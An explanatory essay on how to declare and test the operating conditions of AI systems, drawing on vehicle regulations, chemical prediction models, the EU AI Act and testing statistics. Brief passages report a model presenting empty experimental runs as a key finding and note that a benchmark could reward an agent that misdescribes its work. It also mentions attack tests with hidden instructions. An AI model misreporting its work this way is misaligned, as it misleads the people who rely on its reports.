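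Autonomy grades and attack tests still depend on conditions that have no metric. An agent at autonomy level L2 must ask for help when its confidence falls below a threshold, but the definition of L2 doesn't set the threshold. Tuan and Sanyal list four types of attack to test, including hidden instructions and attempts to talk the agent out of a compliance check. They don't measure the attacker's effort, so two companies could both report that their agents resisted all four types, even if one tried each attack once and the other had specialists work on them for a month.

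### Top of an index, below standard at work

Developers often quote an average over many benchmarks instead of describing any conditions. The research group Epoch AI publishes such an average, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped in November 2026. Epoch also tested both models and four others on tasks from its own daily work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

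A model that scores higher on the index may not do better at work either. In October, GPT-6 Astra scored three points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the index, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that on Epoch's tasks each model met 65% of the criteria by which Epoch would judge an employee's work.

In the October test, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, planning an experiment and drafting a short research report. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. With so few tasks and attempts, the tie between the two models could be partly due to luck.

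A score of 65% also does not show how serious the failures are. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these empty results as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues warn that a model may earn most of its points on the easier parts of a task. They also say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted them.

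The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. A customer would want the declaration to cover how clearly defined a task is, but so far Epoch can describe this condition only through examples.

Splitting the index by subject would help a little. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the math part of the index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A ranking also depends on who chooses the tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, although they consider it bad at software engineering. They deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate, so a buyer in those industries would learn little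 from the overall ranking.

### What developers print beside the score

A system card, in which a developer describes the tests and safeguards for a new model, is the closest thing most language models have to a declared envelope. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card for GPT-6.2 has sections on biological threats, cyber threats, AI self-improvement, safeguards and resistance to **jailbreaks** (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). These headings sort the evidence by type of harm, but a customer using the model for ordinary work would need it sorted by condition, with results for vague requests, unfamiliar formats and inexperienced users.

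Developers do state conditions that have units. OpenAI's launch page for the earlier GPT-6 Astra gives a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Giving the time with the score is good practice, because a model can often do better with more time. But the same page says that Astra "can take care of tedious tasks like filling out online forms" without saying which forms, or how clearly the user has to explain what to enter.

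The software around the model can matter more than anything else in the declaration. EconoTimes (2026) reports two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles. The organisation that runs the benchmark recorded 62.7% with its standard setup and 99.9% with a different adapter between the model and the test. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%. Both scores are correct. A developer can describe a setup completely, so this condition needs no new metric, but the developer does need to report the setup next to the score.

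Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, from a company that sells workflow software, discloses some of its test conditions clearly. It states that each score comes from the effort setting at which the model did best, so a customer who pays for a lower setting knows to expect less. It leaves out Claude Fable 5.1 because that model ran with another as a fallback, which made its results "not directly comparable". The benchmark places the agent in a small simulated company and scores only the data it leaves behind, not what it tells the user. An agent could therefore update the records correctly, describe its work falsely and still get full marks.

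A developer chooses the tools, effort settings, minutes and adapters, and can write them down. Most of the six conditions in the first table depend on the customer, the task or an attacker, so developers can say much less about them.

### Will one scale ever fit?

Until recently, researchers had no numerical measure of how difficult a task is for AI systems, but two groups each proposed one in March 2025. There is also evidence that a better measure is possible. Kwa and colleagues found that different models tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.7, which fell to 0.38 after they controlled for task length. Something besides length makes certain tasks hard across models, and researchers may learn to measure it.

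The opposing view is that performance depends too much on context for any common scale to work. Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each use, because the same fault has different causes and consequences in a law firm and a hospital. The result with the renamed files supports her view, since a change that doubled the work for people made the task easier for the model. If a wrong word in the instructions can matter more than the length or messiness of a task, a short list of ratings will always miss something that affects performance.

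The engineers who chose thresholds for runway visibility could assume that pilots' eyes would be the same in 20 years. AI developers cannot assume the same of their models. New ones appear every few months with different strengths, so a scale may stop predicting success soon after researchers have finished checking it. METR gave this warning when it introduced its messiness factors. The rapid change in models is probably the strongest reason to doubt that a single scale will last, although it applies less to scales like those of Zhou and colleagues, which describe what a task requires and leave each model's ability to be tested separately.

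Scales for self-contained questions will probably come first. For ambiguity and user expertise, a scale for a single occupation is more realistic than a universal one, because people who do the same job can agree on what a clear request looks like. Adversarial effort may never have a stable scale, because attackers share their methods, and an attack that took an expert a month to develop can take the next person a minute to repeat.

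For a single, well-understood task, a user may not need a scale. Epoch dropped one basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch's staff now leave part of that work to AI.

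## How can a limit be written for a condition that cannot be measured?

A developer who can't measure a condition can still write a limit that others can check. They can name a place, a date or the items on a list, describe grades, publish a set of examples, name the people who will judge, use a measurable proxy with a margin, or state what the system doesn't cover. Most declarations combine several of these.

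The developer has to write the limit, because outsiders can't reconstruct it afterwards. According to AVSC (2020), a guide from a consortium of carmakers and ride-hailing companies, a third party cannot determine an automated vehicle's complete operational design domain (ODD) through testing.

### Places, dates and lists

AVSC's guide summarizes a sample ODD as "the urban center of Detroit, Michigan, during daylight hours in fair weather", then replaces the vague words with details. The "urban center" is the area between three motorways and a street along the river, excluding the surroundings of two public buildings. "Daylight" means the sun is at or above the horizon.

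An outsider can use a map, an almanac and the vehicle's position records to check whether a trip stayed within these limits. AVSC prefers mapped streets to types of road because traffic engineers' labels, such as "arterial" and "collector", are subjective. The seasonal zones for ships similarly rely on a chart and a calendar instead of wave measurements.

This form of limit fails when the condition changes but the place or date does not. Roadworks can make a permitted street unsuitable overnight, so the Detroit operator has to coordinate with the city and remove such streets from the network. The daylight limit has a more serious flaw, because it includes the minutes after sunrise, when low sun can shine straight into a camera. An almanac also gives the sun's angle, so a developer could exclude those minutes as precisely as the night.

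For software, a developer can set the limit by listing the languages, file types or tools that a claim covers, and a customer can compare the list with the job. But a list of languages leaves out how well the user writes in them.

### Grades and examples

"Fair weather" is harder to replace, so AVSC offers grades. It classes rain as light, moderate or heavy by its hourly rate, and divides fog into five grades by how far a person can see. Visibility is below 61 metres in grade 5, the thickest, and between 61 and 244 metres in grade 4. Someone who can make out a building 300 metres away knows that the fog is grade 3 at worst. As with runway condition codes, two people can compare observations without first agreeing on what "thick" means.

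Grades only help if the declaration covers all of them. The Detroit sample puts light rain inside the ODD, and mist and grade 5 fog outside it. Read literally, it doesn't classify moderate rain or fog of grades 3 and 4. A person would probably guess that these are outside too, but a developer shouldn't make people guess. Like the Capri project's sample, it also gives a wind limit, 31 mph, without specifying whether this is an average or a gust. A version written as sentences allows gusts of up to 35 mph.

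A reference set uses examples to show what a condition includes. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, uses standard dummies to represent pedestrians and cyclists in tests. People differ in height, clothing and movement, so "a pedestrian" is hard to specify in numbers. But a laboratory can obtain the same type of dummy and repeat the test. The approval documents must record enough detail for it to do so.

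Reference sets fail on cases unlike any of their examples. If the example is a standard dummy, readers can't tell whether the claim covers a person on crutches or a child in a Halloween costume. A set of only obvious cases also leaves the boundary unclear, so a useful set includes borderline cases and explains why each is in or out.

### Judges, proxies and exclusions

When a condition is hard to describe, the developer can at least name who decides. Regulation No. 171 does this for limits that the car cannot detect. The manufacturer must document each limit and justify, "to the satisfaction of the Type Approval Authority" (the government body that approves the vehicle), why the car is still safe. An outsider can check who made the decision and whether they had a financial stake in the car's sales, but can't repeat the judgement. An authority in another country might have decided differently.

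A limit can be written using a proxy that is easier to check. When a developer allows "moderate rain", the vehicle may not measure rain. AVSC explains that the label is a proxy for how much the rain obstructs the sensors, and that it should give people a "reasonable (not exact)" idea of when the vehicle will be available. It warns that such labels may not be suitable for working out afterwards how the vehicle should have behaved. That is a serious weakness, because an accident investigator would want to use the declared limit to do that.

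Proxies also let manufacturers declare a limit without revealing trade secrets. DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), a paper from the French transport ministry, says that what a system can detect and recognise is probably its maker's most sensitive information. It suggests the type of road and the speed limit as proxies for the traffic hazards a vehicle will meet. But it notes that a safe system must cope with drivers who break the speed limit.

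A margin can cover part of this gap. Suppose a developer limits a system to roads with a speed limit of 80 km/h, where one driver in a hundred exceeds 105 km/h. Testing with other cars at up to 110 km/h, instead of only up to 80, would cover most speeding drivers. AVSC asks for a similar allowance for measurement error. If the wind limit is 31 mph and the vehicle's gauge is accurate to within 3 mph, the vehicle should stop at a reading of 28 mph.

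An explicit exclusion names something the claim does not cover, so it requires no measurement. Under China's GB/T 45312-2025, for example, a manufacturer can mark an item as not allowed. If a car crashes at a toll station, anyone with the declaration can check whether the manufacturer had excluded toll stations.

A list of exclusions omits any condition that nobody thought of, and users may not remember a long list. DGITM argues that drivers can't be expected to know in detail which hazards their car can handle, and that including hazards in the ODD would make it unclear who is responsible. It prefers to define the ODD mainly by roads and visibility, and to require a highly automated system to handle any traffic hazard that occurs there. This is a good rule for a car that drives itself, but a developer of a language model can rarely make such a broad promise, so a list of known failures is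 still better than no list.

### What UN Regulation No. 171 requires

Regulation No. 171 took effect in September 2024 and covers systems like Tesla's FSD (Supervised). It defines system boundaries as the "verifiable or measurable limits or conditions" within which the manufacturer designed the system to assist.

The "or" means a boundary doesn't need a number. For example, the regulation defines a highway as a road that is closed to pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between traffic in opposite directions. Anyone can check whether a road qualifies by looking at the signs and the barrier.

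The definition also includes conditions "which impact the system's ability to operate as intended". Low sun would count if it impairs the cameras, even if the manufacturer never set a limit for it. The definition is unclear about whether these conditions must also be verifiable.

The regulation uses three phrases to separate duties by how far a system can meet them and how assessors can verify them:

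| Wording | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "shall" | The system must always comply, including in all relevant tests | Assist only within its designed speed range |
| "shall aim to" | The system should generally comply, but circumstances may prevent it | Detect its own boundaries |
| "shall be designed to" | Tests of performance can't easily verify this, so assessors examine the design | Keep the driver engaged |

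The difference matters most when a car leaves its boundaries. The system "shall aim to" detect this, but once it has, it "shall" switch to standby and notify the driver immediately. A car therefore breaks the rule if it detects fog as a boundary and doesn't notify the driver, but not necessarily if it fails to detect it.

AI developers could use the same distinction. "The agent never sends an email without approval" is a "shall", and a single failure disproves it. "The agent asks when an instruction is unclear" is probably an "aim to", so a customer should ask for a success rate. To check "we designed the agent to discourage overreliance", the customer would need to see the design.

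Appendix 3 of the regulation's third annex lists conditions that a manufacturer should consider when explaining what the system can detect. They include road surfaces, lane markings, roadworks, fog, precipitation, light and other road users. The list is only guidance and has no units or grades. An assessor can use it to check whether a manufacturer has left out a condition, such as fog, but not to compare two manufacturers' answers about that condition.

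Appendix 4, the Declaration of System Capability, is more precise. It lists scenarios such as a stationary car ahead or a pedestrian crossing the road. For most of them, the manufacturer declares the highest speed at which the system avoids a collision without the driver's help. The appendix has separate columns for braking at up to 5 m/s² and for harder braking.

These speeds also imply how far away the system must recognise an obstacle. Braking at 5 m/s², a car travelling at *v* metres per second needs *v*²/10 metres to stop, which is 77 metres from 100 km/h and 130 metres from 130 km/h. A manufacturer that declares its system can stop for a stationary car from 130 km/h is therefore also claiming that the system recognises the car from at least 130 metres away. A track test of that claim checks how well the system can see, at least in the weather on the day of the test.

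The system has a declared capability if it succeeds in at least 90% of the corresponding tests, and the manufacturer must document this. The authority's own check is much smaller. It carries out or witnesses two runs, with a third if one of them fails, and the system needs two successes. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of passing is:

*p*² + 2*p*²(1 − *p*) = *p*²(3 − 2*p*)

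A system that succeeds 90% of the time has a 97% chance of passing, but one that succeeds only 70% of the time has a 78% chance. The authority may demand more runs, but if it doesn't, its check depends heavily on the manufacturer's documents.

The form also lists nine road events, including toll stations, long-term roadworks and traffic lights. For each, the manufacturer states whether it is a boundary and whether the system can respond to it or warn the driver early. For lane changes, the manufacturer declares the distance at which the system can respond to a motorcycle, and the conditions that shorten this distance. Fog and glare would belong among those conditions, but the form doesn't set any units or grades for them, so the manufacturer gives numbers for staged events and describes weather in free text.

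UNECE received a proposal in April 2026 to amend the regulation, including its paragraphs on system boundaries, so some of this wording may change.

### The domain of a chemical prediction model

Chemical regulators have had to set limits on how unfamiliar a case can be, which is also a problem for AI developers. They use models that predict a chemical's properties, such as toxicity, from its structure. These models are unreliable for chemicals too unlike those in their training data.

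The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has principles for validating such models, and the third is that each should have "a defined domain of applicability". The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship [(Q)SAR] Models* (2007) defines this domain as the range of chemical structures and effects in which the model "makes predictions with a given reliability". According to REACH Online's *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)*, the EU's chemicals law allows a company to use a prediction instead of a test only if the substance falls within the model's domain and other conditions are met.

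The simplest way to compute a domain is to take the range of each property in the training data. The OECD's example is a model that predicts the narcotic effect of alcohols from their molecular weight. It was trained on ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, which have 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 carbon atoms. Pentanol has 5, so it is inside the domain. Methanol has 1 and octanol has 8, so they are outside.

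With several properties, the ranges form a box, and some corners of it may contain no training data. If the training data contain light, soluble chemicals and heavy, insoluble ones, a heavy, soluble chemical is inside the box even though the model was not trained on anything like it.

A second common method uses **leverage**, which measures how far a chemical is from the centre of the training data. For a model with one property *x* and *n* training chemicals, the leverage is:

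*h* = 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)² / Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

Here *x̄* is the average of the training values *x*ᵢ. Model developers generally treat a leverage above 3*p*/*n* as a warning, where *p* is the number of properties plus one. For the five alcohols, the warning level is 3 × 2 / 5 = 1.2. Molecular weight rises by the same amount with each carbon atom, so we can use the number of carbon atoms as *x*. The average is then 4.4, and the squared differences from it add up to 17.2.

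| Alcohol | Carbon atoms | By range | Leverage | By leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentanol | 5 | Inside | 0.22 | Inside |
| Octanol | 8 | Outside | 0.95 | Inside |
| Nonanol | 9 | Outside | 1.43 | Outside |

The methods disagree about octanol, so a developer has to declare which method they used to draw the boundary. The disagreement is partly due to the tiny training set, which makes the warning level very loose. A more realistic model in the OECD's guidance, with 86 training chemicals and one property, has a warning level of 0.07. Six of those 86 chemicals exceed it.

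A model can also make a bad prediction for a chemical inside its domain. Acrolein, for example, is considerably more toxic than expected from the pattern for related chemicals. If developers find several such chemicals that act by a different mechanism, the OECD suggests improving the model or writing an exclusion rule. It warns that a broader domain usually means less reliable predictions, and that the calculation can support an expert's judgement but can't replace it.

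AI developers can adopt the principle more easily than the calculations, because chemists can often predict a particular effect from a few properties of a molecule, but nobody has an equally short list of properties for a letter or a request to an agent. Developers can still publish examples of the cases they tested the system on, so that customers can compare their own cases with them.

### What Article 13 requires

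The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to tell the organisations that use them about conditions like these. High-risk systems include certain tools for recruitment or credit scoring, and AI safety components in some regulated products. Under the current text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for use must include:

- the system's intended purpose
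- the level of accuracy that users can expect, with its metrics, and the "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it
- known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse
- where appropriate, performance for specific groups of people and specifications for the input data

Article 13 requires metrics for accuracy but not for the circumstances that affect it, so a developer could write that accuracy falls "with poor-quality scans" without defining poor quality. A regulator could object, because the instructions must also be "concise, complete, correct and clear", but the article doesn't prescribe better wording. A few sample scans, with the accuracy for each grade of quality, would be far more useful to a customer than that phrase.

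These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

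### Rewriting a claim about "routine" letters

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads doctors' referral letters and sends each one to a hospital clinic. The company claims that the assistant picks the right clinic for at least 98% of "routine" letters. As with "good visibility", a hospital can't check this claim, because the company can say that any letter the assistant got wrong wasn't routine.

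The company therefore writes a sorting rule. A letter is routine if it asks for one non-urgent appointment about one health problem and includes the test results that the clinic needs. Two nurses then apply the rule separately to the same 200 letters:

| | Nurse B: routine | Nurse B: not routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A: routine | 120 | 15 | 135 |
| Nurse A: not routine | 15 | 50 | 65 |
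| Total | 135 | 65 | 200 |

The nurses agree on 170 letters, or 85%. But they would agree on many letters even if they sorted at random, because both call most letters routine. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this. *TRIAGE*, a review of measures for medical AI, gives the formula:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Each nurse calls 67.5% of the letters routine and 32.5% not routine, so:

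*p*ₑ = 0.675² + 0.325² = 0.561

κ = (0.85 − 0.561) / (1 − 0.561) = 0.66

This figure is uncertain because it is based on only 200 letters. The standard error formula in *Modified T2 Statistics for Improved Detection of Aided Cortical Auditory Evoked Potentials*, a study of hearing tests for infants, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.77.

There is no agreement on whether 0.66 is good. It is "moderate" on the scale in *A Test of Reliability*, a study of diagnoses by physicians, but "substantial" on the scale in *Intrarater and interrater reliability of three classifications for scapular dyskinesis in athletes*, a study of shoulder problems. The company should therefore publish the number without either label.

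Kappa also depends on the mix of letters. Suppose that at another hospital the nurses agree that 165 letters are routine and 5 are not, and disagree on the other 30, again split evenly in each direction. They still agree on 85% of the letters, but chance agreement is now 82%, so kappa falls to 0.17. The company should therefore publish the counts alongside kappa.

The most useful figure for the hospital may be a simpler one. Of the 135 letters that one nurse calls routine, the other disagrees about 15, or one in nine. Suppose the assistant sends 98% of the undisputed letters to the right clinic, but only 70% of the disputed ones. If both nurses must call a letter routine, the hospital gets 98% accuracy on 120 letters. If one nurse sorts alone, it gets about 95% on 135 letters. The claim therefore has to specify who sorts the letters, and it could read as follows:

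> The assistant sends at least 98% of routine referral letters at this hospital to the right clinic. A letter is routine if it asks for one non-urgent appointment about one health problem and includes the test results the clinic needs. Two of the hospital's nurses must apply this rule separately, before they see the assistant's answer, and both must call the letter routine. Two nurses applied the rule to the attached set of 200 letters. They agreed that 120 were routine and 50 were not, and disagreed on 30 (Cohen's kappa 0.66, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.77). We make no claim about letters on which the nurses disagree, or about letters concerning children.

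The company can no longer call a letter unusual just because the assistant got it wrong, since the nurses have already sorted it. The hospital can give the attached letters to its own nurses and check whether they sort them the same way.

The new claim still has weaknesses. Two nurses with the same training can agree and both be wrong, for example by overlooking the same sign of an urgent illness. Having two nurses read every letter may also take more time than the assistant saves. The hospital could use two nurses for a trial period and then one, if it accepts the lower accuracy. Because real referral letters are confidential, the company would have to remove patients' details or write realistic substitutes, which may be tidier than the letters doctors send.

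The 30 disputed letters show where the rule needs work. If most of them mention a second health problem in passing, the company can add a sentence about such letters to the rule. It should then measure the nurses' agreement again on new letters, because nurses who have discussed the old ones will probably agree about them even if the rule hasn't improved.

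## How can such a claim be tested before release?

Suppose a developer promises that a classifier can tell cats from dogs in 90% of photos taken in Germany. The classifier recognises 95% of cats but only 85% of dogs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines two testers who each check the promise with 1,000 photos. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs, measures 94% and passes the system. The other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs, measures 86% and fails it. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, which gives an accuracy of 90.7%, just above the promised 90%.

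As with Workado's text detector, the overall accuracy depends on the mix. When nobody knows the share of cats, the developer can only claim an accuracy between 85% and 95%. If the developer knows that cats make up between 40% and 70% of the photos, that range narrows to between 89% and 92%.

The developer could also make a separate promise for each group, which would hold for any mix of groups. In Wiesbrock's example of why this matters ethically, a railway system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. If it misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but two dark-skinned people in 100 million, it roughly meets the requirement on average in an evenly mixed population but doesn't meet it for the dark-skinned half.

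### Building a model of the surroundings

Wiesbrock wants developers and customers to agree on the mix before testing and to write it into the operational design domain (ODD). He demonstrates this for automatic trains, in five steps:

1. The engineers write an **ontology**, a structured list of what the train may meet and the properties of each item. They divide each property into classes, such as sharp and gentle curves. A combination of classes, such as "freight line, heavy rain, evening", is an abstract test case.
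2. They give each property its frequencies. In Wiesbrock's example, 10% of tracks are urban and 40% are freight lines.
3. They describe how the properties depend on each other. For example, high-speed lines have fewer sharp curves.
4. A program draws test cases at these frequencies and fills in the details, so that "fast" might become 87 km/h. A simulator can then turn each case into images.
5. The developer and customer agree on the highest acceptable failure rate and on how much risk of a wrong verdict they will accept. These choices determine when testing can stop.

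To see why the third step matters, suppose it snows on 10% of days and 60% of days are warm. If the program draws snow and temperature independently, 6% of the test cases will have snow on a warm day, which doesn't happen, and 4% will have snow on a cold day. Once the engineers rule out warm snow, the program has to put all the snow on cold days to keep snow at 10% overall, so it snows in a quarter of the cold cases. Wiesbrock's algorithms make this adjustment automatically while keeping the overall frequency of each property.

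Engineers also have to decide how finely to divide the classes. Wiesbrock suggests dividing them until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class, though he concedes that doing this systematically is hardly possible.

An experiment in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) gives the approach some support. The researchers tested a pedestrian classification network whose developer reported an accuracy of about 95.5%. Test sets that gave every combination of properties roughly equal weight produced clearly different results. Sets that followed the frequency of each property came much closer to the developer's figure, and including the dependencies between properties helped further. Frequencies estimated from web statistics and the researchers' own experience worked about as well as those counted in the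 data. But all the test photos came from the network's training data, so the experiment shows only that the method can reproduce the developer's figure, not that the figure holds on the street. Wiesbrock has yet to try the full method in depth on a concrete AI system.

### Where do the frequencies come from?

Wiesbrock takes his frequencies from statistics offices, weather records, railway institutes and web searches. For the movements of trains and cars, he assumes that all classes are equally likely. A weather service can say how often visibility falls below 200 metres, but no office counts ambiguous requests or routine letters. Someone first has to define such conditions, then collect real cases and have people sort them.

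Records of use can help testers estimate the **operational profile**, which is the software engineering term for how often users make each kind of demand. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmark scores can't stand in for reliability because a benchmark's mix of tasks may differ from that of users. They point to OpenAI's data on how people use ChatGPT as a source for a profile. Such data can show how many requests concern programming, but not how many are ambiguous. Their method also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, which excludes most agents.

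A developer without records of how often each condition occurs can declare a range of frequencies and show how much it affects the estimated failure rate. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, studied a system that reads a chemical's official hazard statements from a web page. They assumed that 20% of the chemicals would have one hazard statement and the rest several. When three language models voted on each answer, the estimated failure rate was between 3.6% and 6.2%. Letting the 20% share vary between 5% and 35% increased the width of this range from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

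Their two groups depend on the number of hazard statements, which is part of what the system is supposed to find out, so a customer can't tell in advance which group a new chemical belongs to. This problem would be common for conditions without a metric. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest that a proxy such as the size of the molecule would be needed.

Experts sometimes choose the frequencies for safety reasons. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) describes a camera system that looks for intruding drones. Its declared domain has drones equally likely to appear anywhere in the image, but in the original data 70% of the objects were in a small area at the centre. The engineers moved objects within existing images and created new ones, which more than tripled the size of the dataset. In normal operation a radar would point the camera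 at the drone, so central positions might be more common, but the engineers ignored this because they didn't trust the radar enough. The even spread is a precaution, so an accuracy figure based on it doesn't predict average accuracy in use.

### How many cases are enough?

If a system fails in a share *p* of cases and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect run at 95% confidence:

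*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 trials without a failure, this is about 1%. The same formula gives the estimate that reviewers would have to read 300,000 hospital summaries to confirm Pieces' advertised error rate.

The bound holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. If six of the 300 trials took place in fog, the failure rate in fog could be as high as 39%. If none did, the test sets no limit on the failure rate in fog. A tester who cares about fog could run 150 trials in fog and 150 in clear air, which would limit the failure rate to about 2% in each. To get an overall figure, the tester would weight the two results by how common fog is.

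Demanding a perfect run also rejects many good systems. A system that fails in 0.5% of cases is twice as good as a 1% limit requires, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. Wiesbrock uses a standard formula that allows some failures:

*n* ≥ (*z*_α √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*_β √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p*₀ − *p*)²

Here *p*₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and *p* is the rate the developer expects. The value *z*_α depends on the accepted risk of rejecting a good system, and *z*_β on the risk of passing a bad one. If *p*₀ is 1%, *p* is 0.5%, the risk of rejecting a good system is 20% (*z*_α = 0.84) and the risk of passing a bad one is 5% (*z*_β = 1.64), the test needs about 1,990 cases. The system passes if it fails no more than 12 of them.

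The permitted number of failures matters as much as the number of tests. To check a claimed failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point, Wiesbrock and Großmann call for at least 9,326 tests for a single class of similar cases, with no more than 513 failures. But 513 failures is 5.5% of the tests, so a system with a true failure rate of 5.5% would pass about half the time.

Testers also have to fix the number of trials and the number of failures allowed in advance. With a failure limit of 1%, a plan that allows no failures needs 299 trials, and a plan that allows one needs 473. Suppose a tester runs 299 trials, sees one failure and only then decides to continue to 473. A system that fails in exactly 1% of cases then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it can pass at either 299 or 473 trials.

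Repeating the same case adds less evidence than testing a new one. Tunctürk and colleagues ran each of three models ten times on nine chemicals and got 267 usable results, but put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed seven times, always on the same chemical. When the researchers counted chemicals instead of runs, they could no longer tell whether voting was better or worse than using the best model alone. If 300 trials without a failure consist of 30 letters tested ten times each, and the system always treats the same letter in the same way, the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5% instead of 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives a method for calculating cautious bounds when testers suspect such links between trials, using the most pessimistic starting assumption consistent with what the assessor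 already believes.

### When cases are in the wrong group

All these calculations assume that the testers have sorted the cases correctly. Suppose an assistant handles 98% of routine letters correctly but only 80% of other letters, and a tenth of the letters filed as routine are not routine. The measured accuracy is:

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 80% = 96.2%

The claim of 98% is true, but the test seems to refute it. Filing errors can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose the assistant gets 980 of 1,000 routine letters right. If a nurse wrongly excludes 50 difficult ones, including 40 that the assistant got right, its measured accuracy rises to 98.9%. High agreement between nurses doesn't rule out either kind of error.

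Even random errors that cancel out on average can bias a test. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos that researchers use to compare image classifiers. To make the new set as difficult as the original, the researchers matched photos by "selection frequency", the share of people who agreed that a photo showed the object named in its label. The classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new set.

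Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the fall to this matching. Only about ten people had rated each photo, so the ratings were partly luck. The new photos came from a pool with many confusing images, some of which got high ratings by chance. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times. A few will land heads every time and look like coins that always do, but ten more flips would show the difference.

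Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 people rate each photo. The new photos had seemed slightly easier than the old ones in the earlier ratings, with an average selection frequency of 73% against 71%, but they were harder in the fresh ratings, at 80.7% against 85.2%. After correcting for the bias, the researchers estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall in accuracy remained unexplained. A developer who picks test cases by a rough rating of difficulty should therefore have new people rate the chosen cases before publishing a result.

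Testers can also be unsure what kind of failure they have recorded. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) derives cautious reliability bounds for this situation, based on the worst case compatible with the assessor's prior beliefs.

### Why unlabelled cases are not enough

Before release, a developer can often get real cases from a customer but not the correct answers. A hospital might provide 10,000 old letters without paying anyone to check where each should have gone. Estimating the system's accuracy from the letters alone requires an assumption about how they differ from those in the original test.

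Suppose an assistant marks a letter as urgent if it mentions chest pain. The original test has 500 urgent letters, of which 450 mention chest pain, and 500 non-urgent letters, of which 150 do. The assistant correctly classifies 450 urgent letters and 350 non-urgent ones, or 80% of the total. At a new hospital, 42% of letters mention chest pain, compared with 60% in the test.

Perhaps the new hospital receives fewer letters about chest pain, but a given letter is as likely to be urgent as before. This is called **covariate shift**. In the test, 75% of letters that mentioned chest pain were urgent and 87.5% of the rest were not, so accuracy is now 0.42 × 75% + 0.58 × 87.5%, or 82%.

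Alternatively, urgent cases may be rarer at the new hospital, but doctors describe urgent and non-urgent cases as before. This is called **label shift**. In that case, the 42% implies that 20% of the letters are urgent, and the accuracy is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70%, or 74%. The share of letters that mention chest pain can't show whether the assistant is slightly better or clearly worse than in the test.

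Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this problem is general. Even if a developer knows everything about the test cases and their answers, and about the new inputs, they can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs only if some assumption also fixes how those inputs relate to their correct answers. No single method can therefore work for every kind of distribution shift.

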